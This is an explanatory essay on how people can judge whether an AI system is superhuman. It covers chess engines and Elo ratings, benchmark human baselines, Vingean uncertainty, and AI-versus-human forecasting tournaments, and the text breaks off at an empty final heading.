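# Recognising superhuman capability without understanding how the system wins

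## What is claimed when a system is called superhuman?

For many years, the best chess engines (programs that choose chess moves) have beaten every human player. The World Computer Chess Championship was last held in October 2024. Its organisers ended it because humans could no longer beat the top programs and strengthening them further had "no real research value", according to a statement quoted in Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*. Hardly anyone disputes that such programs are superhuman at chess. The strongest human players accept this even though they often cannot explain the programs' moves. This raises the questions of what justifies that judgement and whether the same grounds would hold for a task less clearly defined than chess.

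AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a good example. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, on White's back row, and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan eases the pressure on the black king and gives Black time to respond, but according to the paper's analysis, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

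An evaluator (the person or system that judges) may face three gaps with an examinee (the system being judged) of this kind. With a *prediction gap*, the evaluator cannot say what the examinee will do next. For example, most players would have predicted the rook capture. With an *explanation gap*, the evaluator cannot say why the method works, even after watching it. With a *checking gap*, the evaluator cannot tell whether the result is right.

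A person may be unable to predict a system's output but still able to explain and check it. Someone who types a long multiplication into a pocket calculator cannot predict the digits, but can explain how multiplication works and check the product on paper. The explanation gap is also a matter of degree. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal representations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network that seemed to be absent from human play, and used example positions to teach them to four top grandmasters, who afterwards appeared to find AlphaZero's moves more often. The sample was small, but the result suggests that some of what looks inexplicable in an engine's play has just not been explained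 yet.

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, so a beginner can referee a game between two engines. Judging whether a particular move was the best one available is much harder, and people tend to settle it by consulting another engine. Other tasks have no result as easy to recognise as checkmate. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that confirming a fifty-page proof from end to end may be infeasible even where a reader could check a single disputed step. A strategic plan is even harder to check, since its outcome may arrive years later, occur only once, and depend partly on luck. Anyone who reasons from chess to cases like these needs another way to tell whether the system succeeded.

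### Capability, intelligence and breadth

A capability is the ability to do a particular kind of task, such as playing chess, predicting the shape of a protein or translating a contract. A *superhuman capability* is performance on a stated kind of task above that of the best humans, under stated conditions. Intelligence is a broader and more disputed concept, which usually involves ability across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed formally defining an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition as an anchor for its own terms. Nobody could test an agent on all these tasks, but under this definition being the best at chess adds little to an agent's intelligence, because chess is only one of infinitely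 many tasks.

*Superintelligence* is ability far above the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. The usual source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who tentatively defined it as an intellect that outdoes human thinking by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this in its collection of definitions. The definition requires both a wide margin and breadth, so a chess engine does not qualify, because it has that margin only in chess.

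*Position*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues better known as "Levels of AGI", places systems on a grid with axes for breadth and margin. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The breadth axis separates narrow systems, which cover a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general systems, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The margin axis has six levels of performance.

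| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Google Assistant |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
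| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The percentiles are relative to people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" for a general system at level 5. They place Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at level 5 as narrow systems. They place Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower. They call their placements approximate, but this one is easy to defend, because Deep Blue lost the first game and won the match by 3½ to 2½, which is weak evidence that it could outplay every human.

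*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection to the breadth axis from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who complain that it treats generality as a matter of yes or no. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. Definitions of the top level also differ. Morris and colleagues compare a superintelligence with individual people, while Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. A system might therefore be a superintelligence under the 2023 scheme but fall well short under the later one.

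### The vocabulary of testing

Most current claims of superhuman ability concern *language models*, programs that have learned to continue a text by training on large amounts of text. They can use this ability to answer questions, write code or work through a problem in many steps. Evaluators usually measure them with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

The *ground truth* of a task is the correct answer, known independently of the system under test, and an *answer key* is a recorded set of such answers. The two can differ because the people who write keys make mistakes. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found a reading passage in a well-known benchmark according to which shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash one's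 hair with shower gel, and the key has "true", so a careful reader who answers "false" loses a point.

A wrong answer key can be corrected, but Marro and colleagues consider what happens when nobody can write the key. They note that within about five years, mathematics benchmarks went from grade-school arithmetic to research-level problems that take specialists hours or days each. They call it a "post-comprehension regime" when people can no longer reliably do one or more of four things: set questions hard enough for the best models, verify a proposed reference answer, judge a complex answer as a whole, or distinguish a hard question from a badly posed one. This is the checking gap as it arises in testing, where a conjecture is still true or false but nobody can reliably determine which.

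*Elicitation* is the effort spent, through prompting, tools or training, on getting a model to show what it can do. A low score may reflect weak ability or weak elicitation. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as an expert-level system, but add that it may be only competent in most people's hands, because most people cannot write the prompts that produce its best pictures. The score also depends on what is counted as part of the system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools. They concede that a model then seems to gain intelligence whenever someone builds better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

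### What a superhuman claim must specify

Calling a system "superhuman" compares it with people, and the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the task, the people in the comparison group, the time and resources each side gets, and the scoring. Chess has conventions for all of these, including a rating for every serious player. Elsewhere, the evaluator has to choose them and collect a *human baseline*, the performance of some group of people on the same tasks.

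Declerck and colleagues examined how the makers of language benchmarks had done this. Their main case is SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English understanding. The best specialised systems of the time outscored the human baseline on six of them, by 7.8 points in one instance. On almost all ten, the systems answered every question while the people answered only a sample, which was 300 of 1,400 questions on one task and about 3 per cent of the questions on another. One task's baseline came from crowdworkers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Human scoring also varied. Most tasks used the majority vote of several people, which tends to cancel out individual slips, while one averaged their separate scores.

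Declerck and colleagues conclude only that the results do not show that the systems were superhuman or that humans were better. The systems are long out of date, but this hardly affects the criticism, because most of the faults were in the human half of the comparison, and a stronger model would not fix those.

Which humans belong in the baseline depends on the claim. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to measure how close a system comes to ordinary human cognition. This sample suits their purpose but is a poor baseline for a superhuman claim, which compares the system with the human maximum. They acknowledge that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten of their cognitive faculties would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.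 They also hesitate to require a score above the sample's maximum, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to avoid relying on convenience samples by measuring difficulty against the world's population. If a proportion *p* of all people would succeed at an item, its level is −log_B(*p*). With the base *B* set at 10, one person in a thousand would succeed at a level 3 item, and one in a hundred thousand at a level 5 item. Since no test covers the whole world, they use language models to extrapolate from groups for which data exist. They checked this approach by having the models estimate a full sample's success rates from those of a subgroup. The estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average for one set of reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 points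 for an international schools survey. The method is promising for ordinary levels of ability, but it does not extend far enough to support a superhuman claim, because some 80,000 people alive today would succeed even at a level 5 item, and the claim has to cover the best of them.

In practice, evaluators recruit experts, and the result depends on which experts they choose and what those experts may use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a comparison of AI and human scores, lists medical diagnosis among the areas where AI has passed the expert baseline, but notes that the baseline consisted of generalist physicians without access to search. It doesn't show how specialists with reference materials would have done. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours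 reading up on the field beforehand, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. This is elicitation applied to humans, and it should be more common. Still, some tasks may have had only two attempts, so beating the baseline on those tasks would not show that a system is better than the best researchers in the world.

The word "human" means different things in the baselines of *TasteVal* and *AppSci-Bench* (2026). *TasteVal* gave its experts the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, but forbade them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Beating this baseline would show better judgement than an expert's unaided judgement. *AppSci-Bench*, which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, let its two participants per task work with an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that drove the automated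 agent. The agent trailed the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks. If it had beaten this baseline, that would have shown that a person who already has the model adds too little to win.

Neither allowing people tools nor forbidding them is wrong in itself. Morris and colleagues think the right choice may depend on the task. They say a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. But if people may use tools, human performance changes as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which humans match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. To rule this out, they allow their expert groups only the technology available in 2010.

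A claim that a system is superhuman also depends on which human score it is compared with. Romero and colleagues cite a set of doctoral-level science questions on which specialists average about 70 per cent and strong models score 85 to 88. The models beat the average specialist, but one cannot tell from an average whether they beat the best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, their qualifications and the resources they could use. It also asks developers to justify any human summary figure that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. With these details, readers can at least work out what "superhuman" means in a given report.

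### Outcome and process

If a claim specifies all of this and the system wins, whether the win is enough to attribute the capability depends on the criterion chosen. Results under test conditions are enough under the *outcome criterion*, while the *process criterion* also takes into account how the system produces them.

Morris and colleagues adopt the outcome criterion under the heading "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They argue that a system need not think or understand as humans do to meet it, and that what a system can do is easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. In a footnote, they allow that research into the inner workings of models may one day make it practical to measure processes too. Burnell and colleagues also score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. By contrast, Declerck and colleagues argue that a system should be able to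 explain the inferences behind its answers, as people can, before anyone claims its performance is superhuman.

The two criteria often agree in practice. Under either one, an examinee that had memorised the answer key would not count as superhuman. A defender of the outcome criterion would say that the test conditions had failed and ask for fresh questions, while a defender of the process criterion would object to recall as a method, whatever the questions. They would disagree about a system that keeps winning on fresh questions by a method nobody can identify.

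## How can one expect a win without predicting the moves?

A person may have good reason to predict that a chess player will win without being able to predict the player's moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, asked how this is possible in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). In his example, Garry Kasparov plays Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not in contention for the world title. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so his only way to guess either man's next move is to look for the best move he can find. He would therefore make the same guess for both men in any given position. Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is the better player seems not to affect what he expects to see, and he asks whether the belief is just a disguised form of ignorance.

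He answers that the belief is about the result. He expects the final position to be one of the very many in which Kasparov has won, and the better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probable he considers this. That class of positions is vague, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would still count against the belief.

Suppose an observer watches Kasparov play Mr. G, then watches another grandmaster of Mr. G's strength play him instead. In every position, the observer gives a 30% chance to the move he likes best, whoever is playing. Leaving draws aside, he gives Kasparov a 90% chance of winning and the replacement 50%. If a screen then hides which of the two is playing Mr. G, each win by the hidden player multiplies the odds that it is Kasparov by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each loss divides them by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The moves do not shift the odds, because the observer forecasts them the same way for both players.

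A stronger observer would forecast different moves for the two players. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a statistical model that gives a probability to every possible move, using the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves and a profile of the player's skill. The forecasts in Yudkowsky's example are therefore equal because he is weak at chess, not because the two grandmasters play alike.

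Yudkowsky also describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, even without knowing where in the city they started. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads. This kind of prediction is unusual because it covers only the end of the journey, whereas an astronomer who models the planets step by step also predicts where they will be along the way.

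### A player who moves at random

There is a puzzle here, because forecasts for every move in every position should determine a forecast of the result. The chance of a win is the sum, over all possible games that end in a win, of the probabilities of their moves multiplied together:

P(win) = Σ *p*(*m*₁) × *p*(*m*₂) × … × *p*(*m*ₙ)

If the move forecasts are the same for Kasparov and his replacement, this sum is the same for both, so 90% and 50% cannot both be right. There are far too many possible games for anyone to calculate the sum, but it is the winning chance of a player who actually chooses moves at random with these probabilities.

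In a companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines playing chess against a computer that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's moves. His forecast of the next move is then the same whether he faces Kasparov or the computer. Yet he expects to lose badly to Kasparov and beat the computer easily. The computer would be the weaker player because he always plays the best move he can see, while the computer does so only some of the time.

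A simplified game shows where the difference comes from. Suppose each critical position offers eight plausible moves, only one of which keeps the win, and Kasparov always finds it. The observer gives 30% to the move he thinks Kasparov is most likely to play and 10% to each of the other seven. These forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that Kasparov plays the moves rated at 10% about 10% of the time. The random player chooses moves with the same probabilities, independently of which move is right, so it finds the right move with probability 0.3² + 7 × 0.1² = 0.16.

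| Player | Plays the observer's favourite move | Finds the right move | Finds it in five positions out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| The observer | 100% | 30% | 0.24% |
| The random player | 30% | 16% | 0.01% |

The first column of figures does not distinguish Kasparov from the random player, but the other two do. The rules of chess determine which move is right, although the observer cannot work it out. Kasparov's choices depend on which move is right, unlike the random player's. The forecasts of single moves do not reflect that dependence, so the observer has to learn of it in some other way. Yudkowsky likewise explains that he can hold such different expectations only because he is "not logically omniscient".

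The dependence also affects how the observer should react to a surprise. In the simplified game, a move he rated at 10% is certainly right if Kasparov plays it, but has only a 10% chance of being right if the random player does. Yudkowsky says he would groan in the first case and rub his hands in the second. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a later restatement of the argument that uses the chess engine Stockfish 17, explains the groan. A surprising move by a stronger player shows the observer something he did not know about the game, which changes the result he expects.

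How badly the random player does depends on who supplies the forecasts. One reader of the companion essay suggested using Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves, and expected the random player to be extremely strong as a result. A forecaster who had solved chess could give all the probability to moves that preserve the best possible result, and the random player would then never make a mistake. The random player's poor play therefore comes from the difference in skill between Kasparov and the observer.

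### Vingean uncertainty, uncontainability and efficiency

*Vingean uncertainty* is being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the outcome. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found he could not write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself. The idea applies only where a more capable agent has room to do something unexpected. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

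An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot effectively imagine or search through everything it might do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, adds a strong form, in which the agent uses facts that people do not know. Its example is an 11th-century householder who wants a cooler house. He would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to him until somebody switched one on. Similarly, an evaluator who reads an agent's plan in advance may not be able to tell that it will work. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that we may also be unable to put a low upper bound on how well such an agent could do.

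An agent is *efficient* relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer can find no predictable error in its choices. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this to both estimates and strategies. Even a superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if a person could foresee that its estimate would be 10% too high, the superintelligence could have used the same reasoning to correct it. An efficient strategy achieves the agent's own aims at least as well as any alternative the observer can think of. The idea is modelled on the prices of heavily traded shares, which are often wrong in the short term but not in a way anyone can reliably predict.

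An ordinary player who thinks a modern chess program has blundered should therefore conclude that the move is better than it looks or that his own alternative has a flaw. Arbital does not claim this for the best human players, who might sometimes find a better move than the program's. So a system can be superhuman without being efficient relative to all humans. It might win almost every game and still have a weakness that an expert can predict. A player needs little skill to be efficient relative to a weak observer. Yudkowsky would probably find no predictable errors in Mr. G's play either, so efficiency relative to Yudkowsky does not distinguish Mr. G from Kasparov. In the discussion below the article, one critic objected that few arguments about superintelligence rest on such a strong property, and the respondent conceded that it is often stronger than the conclusion requires.

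### Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligent system will do, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
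3. This makes the person as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The third step holds only if the person makes the predictions unaided. Someone could predict the system's decisions perfectly by running a second copy of it, without being any cleverer. The proof also shows only that the person cannot accurately predict all the system's decisions. A club player can foresee many of an engine's moves, such as recapturing a queen, and still lose because of the few he misses.

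Yampolskiy partly accepts these limits. He says that people may still make better-than-chance statistical forecasts and can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps. He also distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability, so his proof addresses the prediction gap but not the explanation gap. He mentions Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can decide about other programs, but the proof does not use it. His rule of thumb that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence is more doubtful. An evaluator cannot infer intelligence from surprise, since a player who moves at random is also surprising.

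### Pinball machines and thermostats

When Yudkowsky's essay appeared, a reader objected that a pinball machine fits his description. The ball's path off the bumpers would be very hard to calculate, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. The reader asked whether gravity was therefore a genius.

One reader replied that, under gravity, water never flows uphill a little so that it can flow downhill a lot later, whereas a chess player may give up a queen to win the game. Another said that people do predict the ball's path, but so quickly that they don't notice. Wherever the ball is, they expect it to move down until it can go no lower. A third pointed out that the probabilities of the individual bounces are enough to work out where the ball will end up. To work out the result of Kasparov's game, one needs to know not only the probabilities of his individual moves but also that he is trying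 to win.

The third reply is the most useful because it suggests a test. If random draws from an observer's forecasts replace the ball's bounces, the ball still ends up in the hole, but if they replace Kasparov's moves, he starts to lose. The test also deals with another reader's example, a fair coin that lands heads about half the time over many tosses even though nobody can predict any one toss. Random draws would also come up heads about half the time. *Introduction to Optimization* similarly contrasts a rock that rolls to the bottom of a crater with a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. The rock would reach the bottom with almost any internal structure, whereas the rocket needs a very specific design even to leave the ground.

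An ordinary thermostat also passes the test. One reader pointed out that if he sets it to 20°C, he can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are there. If the heating came on at random, as often as he expected but regardless of the weather, the temperature would drift. So passing the test shows that a system adjusts its actions to circumstances the observer does not track, but not that it is more capable than the observer.

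To judge a system's capability from an outcome, one needs to know how hard the outcome was to achieve. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes calculating the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent would rate at least as highly as the one it achieved. He then takes the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that fraction, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20 bits. Readers objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts and the resources used. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing by resources in an earlier essay, *Optimization* (2008), but he concedes that exact calculation is impossible for most real problems. In chess, the opponent's strength gives a simpler measure of difficulty.

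### Where the confidence comes from

The argument so far doesn't explain why the observer gives Kasparov a 90% chance of winning. He assumed that figure from the start, just as Yudkowsky had to assume that his friend was a competent driver. The reader who proposed the thermostat gave the obvious source, Kasparov's past wins against ordinary masters. How much such a record proves depends on how one measures it, but two other possible sources of confidence don't require a record.

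One source of confidence is the system's design. Deep Blue's programmers did not know its moves in advance, but they knew that it would choose moves in order to win. This is better evidence of the system's goal than of its ability, because a weak chess program also chooses moves in order to win. The other source is proof. Researchers have built a program that provably plays draughts correctly from the starting position, so one can be sure, without watching it play, that it will not lose from there. Such proofs are rare, and they are unavailable for chess, let alone for business or science.

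Outside solved games, confidence in a win usually comes from a record, either the system's own or that of similar systems. The argument shows what to expect if a system has superior ability, but it gives no evidence that the system has it. The same limit applies when people extend the argument beyond games. According to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, the smarter AIs become, the easier it is to predict that they will reach whatever they are steering toward. Even if this is true, an evaluator still has to find out how capable a particular system is. Only actual success can add to the evidence, since it would be circular to forecast success by assuming the system is superhuman and then use the forecast to support that assumption.

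### When the goal is unknown

Forecasting a win also assumes that the player wants to win. An observer who correctly judges Kasparov's skill will still predict the wrong result if he deliberately loses to a child. If the observer has no idea what an agent wants, almost anything it does can look like success. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *Optimization* that one can explain any behaviour as the pursuit of some preference unless one limits the preferences an agent might have.

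Yudkowsky replied that a supposed goal has to help predict what the agent will do next, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking string, claiming that a mind wanted exactly that string explains nothing, because describing the goal would take as long as writing out the string. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he recommends using some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer the agent's power, then testing both against the rest. So an evaluator who infers a system's goal from one result should not also count that result as proof that the system can achieve its goals. A comment on *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target* suggests watching the process in many settings and keeping only the goals that fit its behaviour in all of them.

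One can sometimes recognise good design without knowing its purpose. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines finding an alien machine with superconducting cables and perfectly meshed gears. These parts carry current and transmit force, which is useful for many different goals. He admits that the inference assumes some order in the aliens' goals, because goals that changed at random from moment to moment would leave nothing to recognise.

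Readers replied that this came close to the watchmaker argument, which infers a divine creator from the apparent design of living things. They pointed out that natural selection, which is not intelligent, has also produced gears and electrical conductors. An observer must therefore know what unintelligent processes can produce before inferring intelligence from good design. Even then, the observer cannot tell from well-made parts whether the machine as a whole has succeeded at anything.

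Predicting an agent from its goals resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*. *Decomposing Agency* summarises this as treating something as an agent if we can predict it more easily by supposing that it has beliefs and desires. Dennett's early example was a chess computer, whose opponent can predict its moves by asking what would be most reasonable in its position. This works only if the opponent can tell what is most reasonable. An opponent facing a much stronger player may still be able to use the stance to predict the result, but learn little from it about the moves. *Relative Abstracted Agency* places prediction methods on a spectrum from simulating the agent to looking only at its goals, and puts an amateur's forecast of a game against Stockfish at the goals-only end.

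The intentional stance does not measure ability, though. *Decomposing Agency* counts cats and countries among the things the stance suits. Its usefulness also depends on who is predicting. Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently powerful mind might model human brains like the moving parts of a machine and have no need to think about what people want.

### Outputs that the designers cannot explain

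Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001) proposed a test for machine creativity that partly depends on whether people can explain a program's output. They called it the Lovelace test after Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician who held that a computing machine could not originate anything. To pass, a program must produce an output by a process it can repeat, which rules out a chance hardware fault. Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, must also be unable to use its architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions to explain how it produced the output.

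This second condition is weak evidence of superhuman ability because it depends on what the designers know as well as on what the program can do. A program could pass when its designers understood it poorly and fail after they had studied it further, even if its behaviour stayed the same. AlphaZero, for example, would win just as many games if researchers could fully explain its play.

The developers of a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules, often cannot explain its mistakes any better than its successes. Arbital notes that a system less competent than people may still be unpredictable, because it searches among options they find hard to think about. AlphaZero's queen move to c1 is evidence of skill because it was the only move that kept White's advantage. A move that lost the advantage might have been just as hard to explain.

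## What does a long record of success show?

Chess players have an agreed way of turning results into a measure of strength, the Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised it in the United States in the 1950s, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1971, according to Regan's *Chess and Informatics* (2017). The difference *d* between two players' ratings gives the score the stronger player should expect, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

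expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Players with equal ratings should each expect an average score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent should expect 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a player rated 800 points higher should expect 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A player can score 0.91 without winning 91% of the games, since 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games give the same score.

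After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 10, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains about 0.9 points for a win and loses about 9.1 for a defeat. The calculation uses only results, so an evaluator who can recognise checkmate can rate AlphaZero without predicting or explaining any of its moves.

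### Engines that only engines can test

Once an engine is far stronger than any human, games against people are a poor measure of its strength. An engine rated 800 Elo points above a grandmaster should lose about one point in 100 games, and one rated 1,200 above should lose about a tenth of a point. Someone who watched 100 games of each kind could hardly tell which engine was better. If the two engines play each other, the difference soon becomes obvious, because the stronger one should score about 0.91 points per game. A few hundred games are enough to detect even a 100-point rating gap, where the stronger engine should score about 0.64 per game.

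Games between engines can also support a claim about how an engine would perform against humans. Suppose one engine scores 0.91 against the best grandmaster, and a newer engine scores 0.91 against the old one. Each score corresponds to a rating gap of about 400 points, or odds of about ten to one. Together, the two gaps give odds of about a hundred to one, so the newer engine should score about 0.99 against the grandmaster even if they never play. This assumes that a single number describes a player's strength against every opponent. The assumption would fail if the grandmaster could exploit a weakness that the older engine never attacks, and some winning systems do have hidden weaknesses.

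Ratings are also relative to the pool of opponents. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 3500 on a list of engines cannot be compared with a rating of 2800 on a list of humans unless enough games connect the two groups. A rating does not measure how close a player is to perfect play, which people can check only where they know the right moves, as in the endgame databases.

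### How many games are enough?

In 1968, David Levy, an International Master, bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. As Regan recounts, Levy won the bet by defeating the program Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½, but he lost one game, the first any computer had won against a master. Chess 4.7 could therefore beat a master, but its record over the whole match showed that it usually would not.

An unbeaten record needs to be long to prove much. If a system loses a fraction *p* of its games, and the games are independent, its chance of not losing any of *n* games is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 300 games, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. A system that has played 300 games without a loss therefore has a loss rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For long records, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so showing a loss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 games without a loss. The bound is very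 weak for short records. If Deep Blue had won all six games of its 1997 match against Kasparov, the same calculation would still have allowed a loss rate of up to 39%.

The bound holds only for opponents and conditions like those tested. Three hundred wins against club players do not show how a system would do against grandmasters. The games must also be independent. If two engines always choose the same move in the same position, 300 games from one starting position will be identical and provide no more evidence than one game.

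A record can also mislead when someone picks it out because it is impressive. If 1,000 people each try to guess ten coin tosses, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. That person's record looks like strong evidence of skill to anyone who does not know about the other 999.

### Forecasts and the Brier score

In forecasting, events decide who was right. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose Anna and Boris forecast three events:

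| Event | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's penalty | Boris's forecast | Boris's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill passes | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| A minister resigns | no | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| A strike ends by Friday | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.27 |

Boris was exactly right twice, but one confident mistake gives him a worse score than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% every time. Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

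The most careful comparison of AI and human forecasters comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems (bots) forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters (Pros) answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, combined their forecasts, and compared this team with the Pros as a team. In the scores below, which use Metaculus's own scoring rule, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the Pros did better.

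| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

The Pros had a clear lead in mid-2025 and almost none a year later. In spring 2026, they were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the average was close because the bots often won by larger margins. Individual Pros have held up better than the team scores suggest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. These figures are consistent with the two sides being equal or with a small real difference in either direction.

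AI has done better in an open competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches. The comparison seems fair, since the Pros were still slightly ahead in the stricter contest.

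Profits from betting are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying a stake about 55,000 times is at most 1 in 55,000. That would be remarkable for a trader chosen in advance, but this one drew attention because his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. Among several hundred thousand traders, a few could get such returns by luck.

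### Is the forecaster adding anything?

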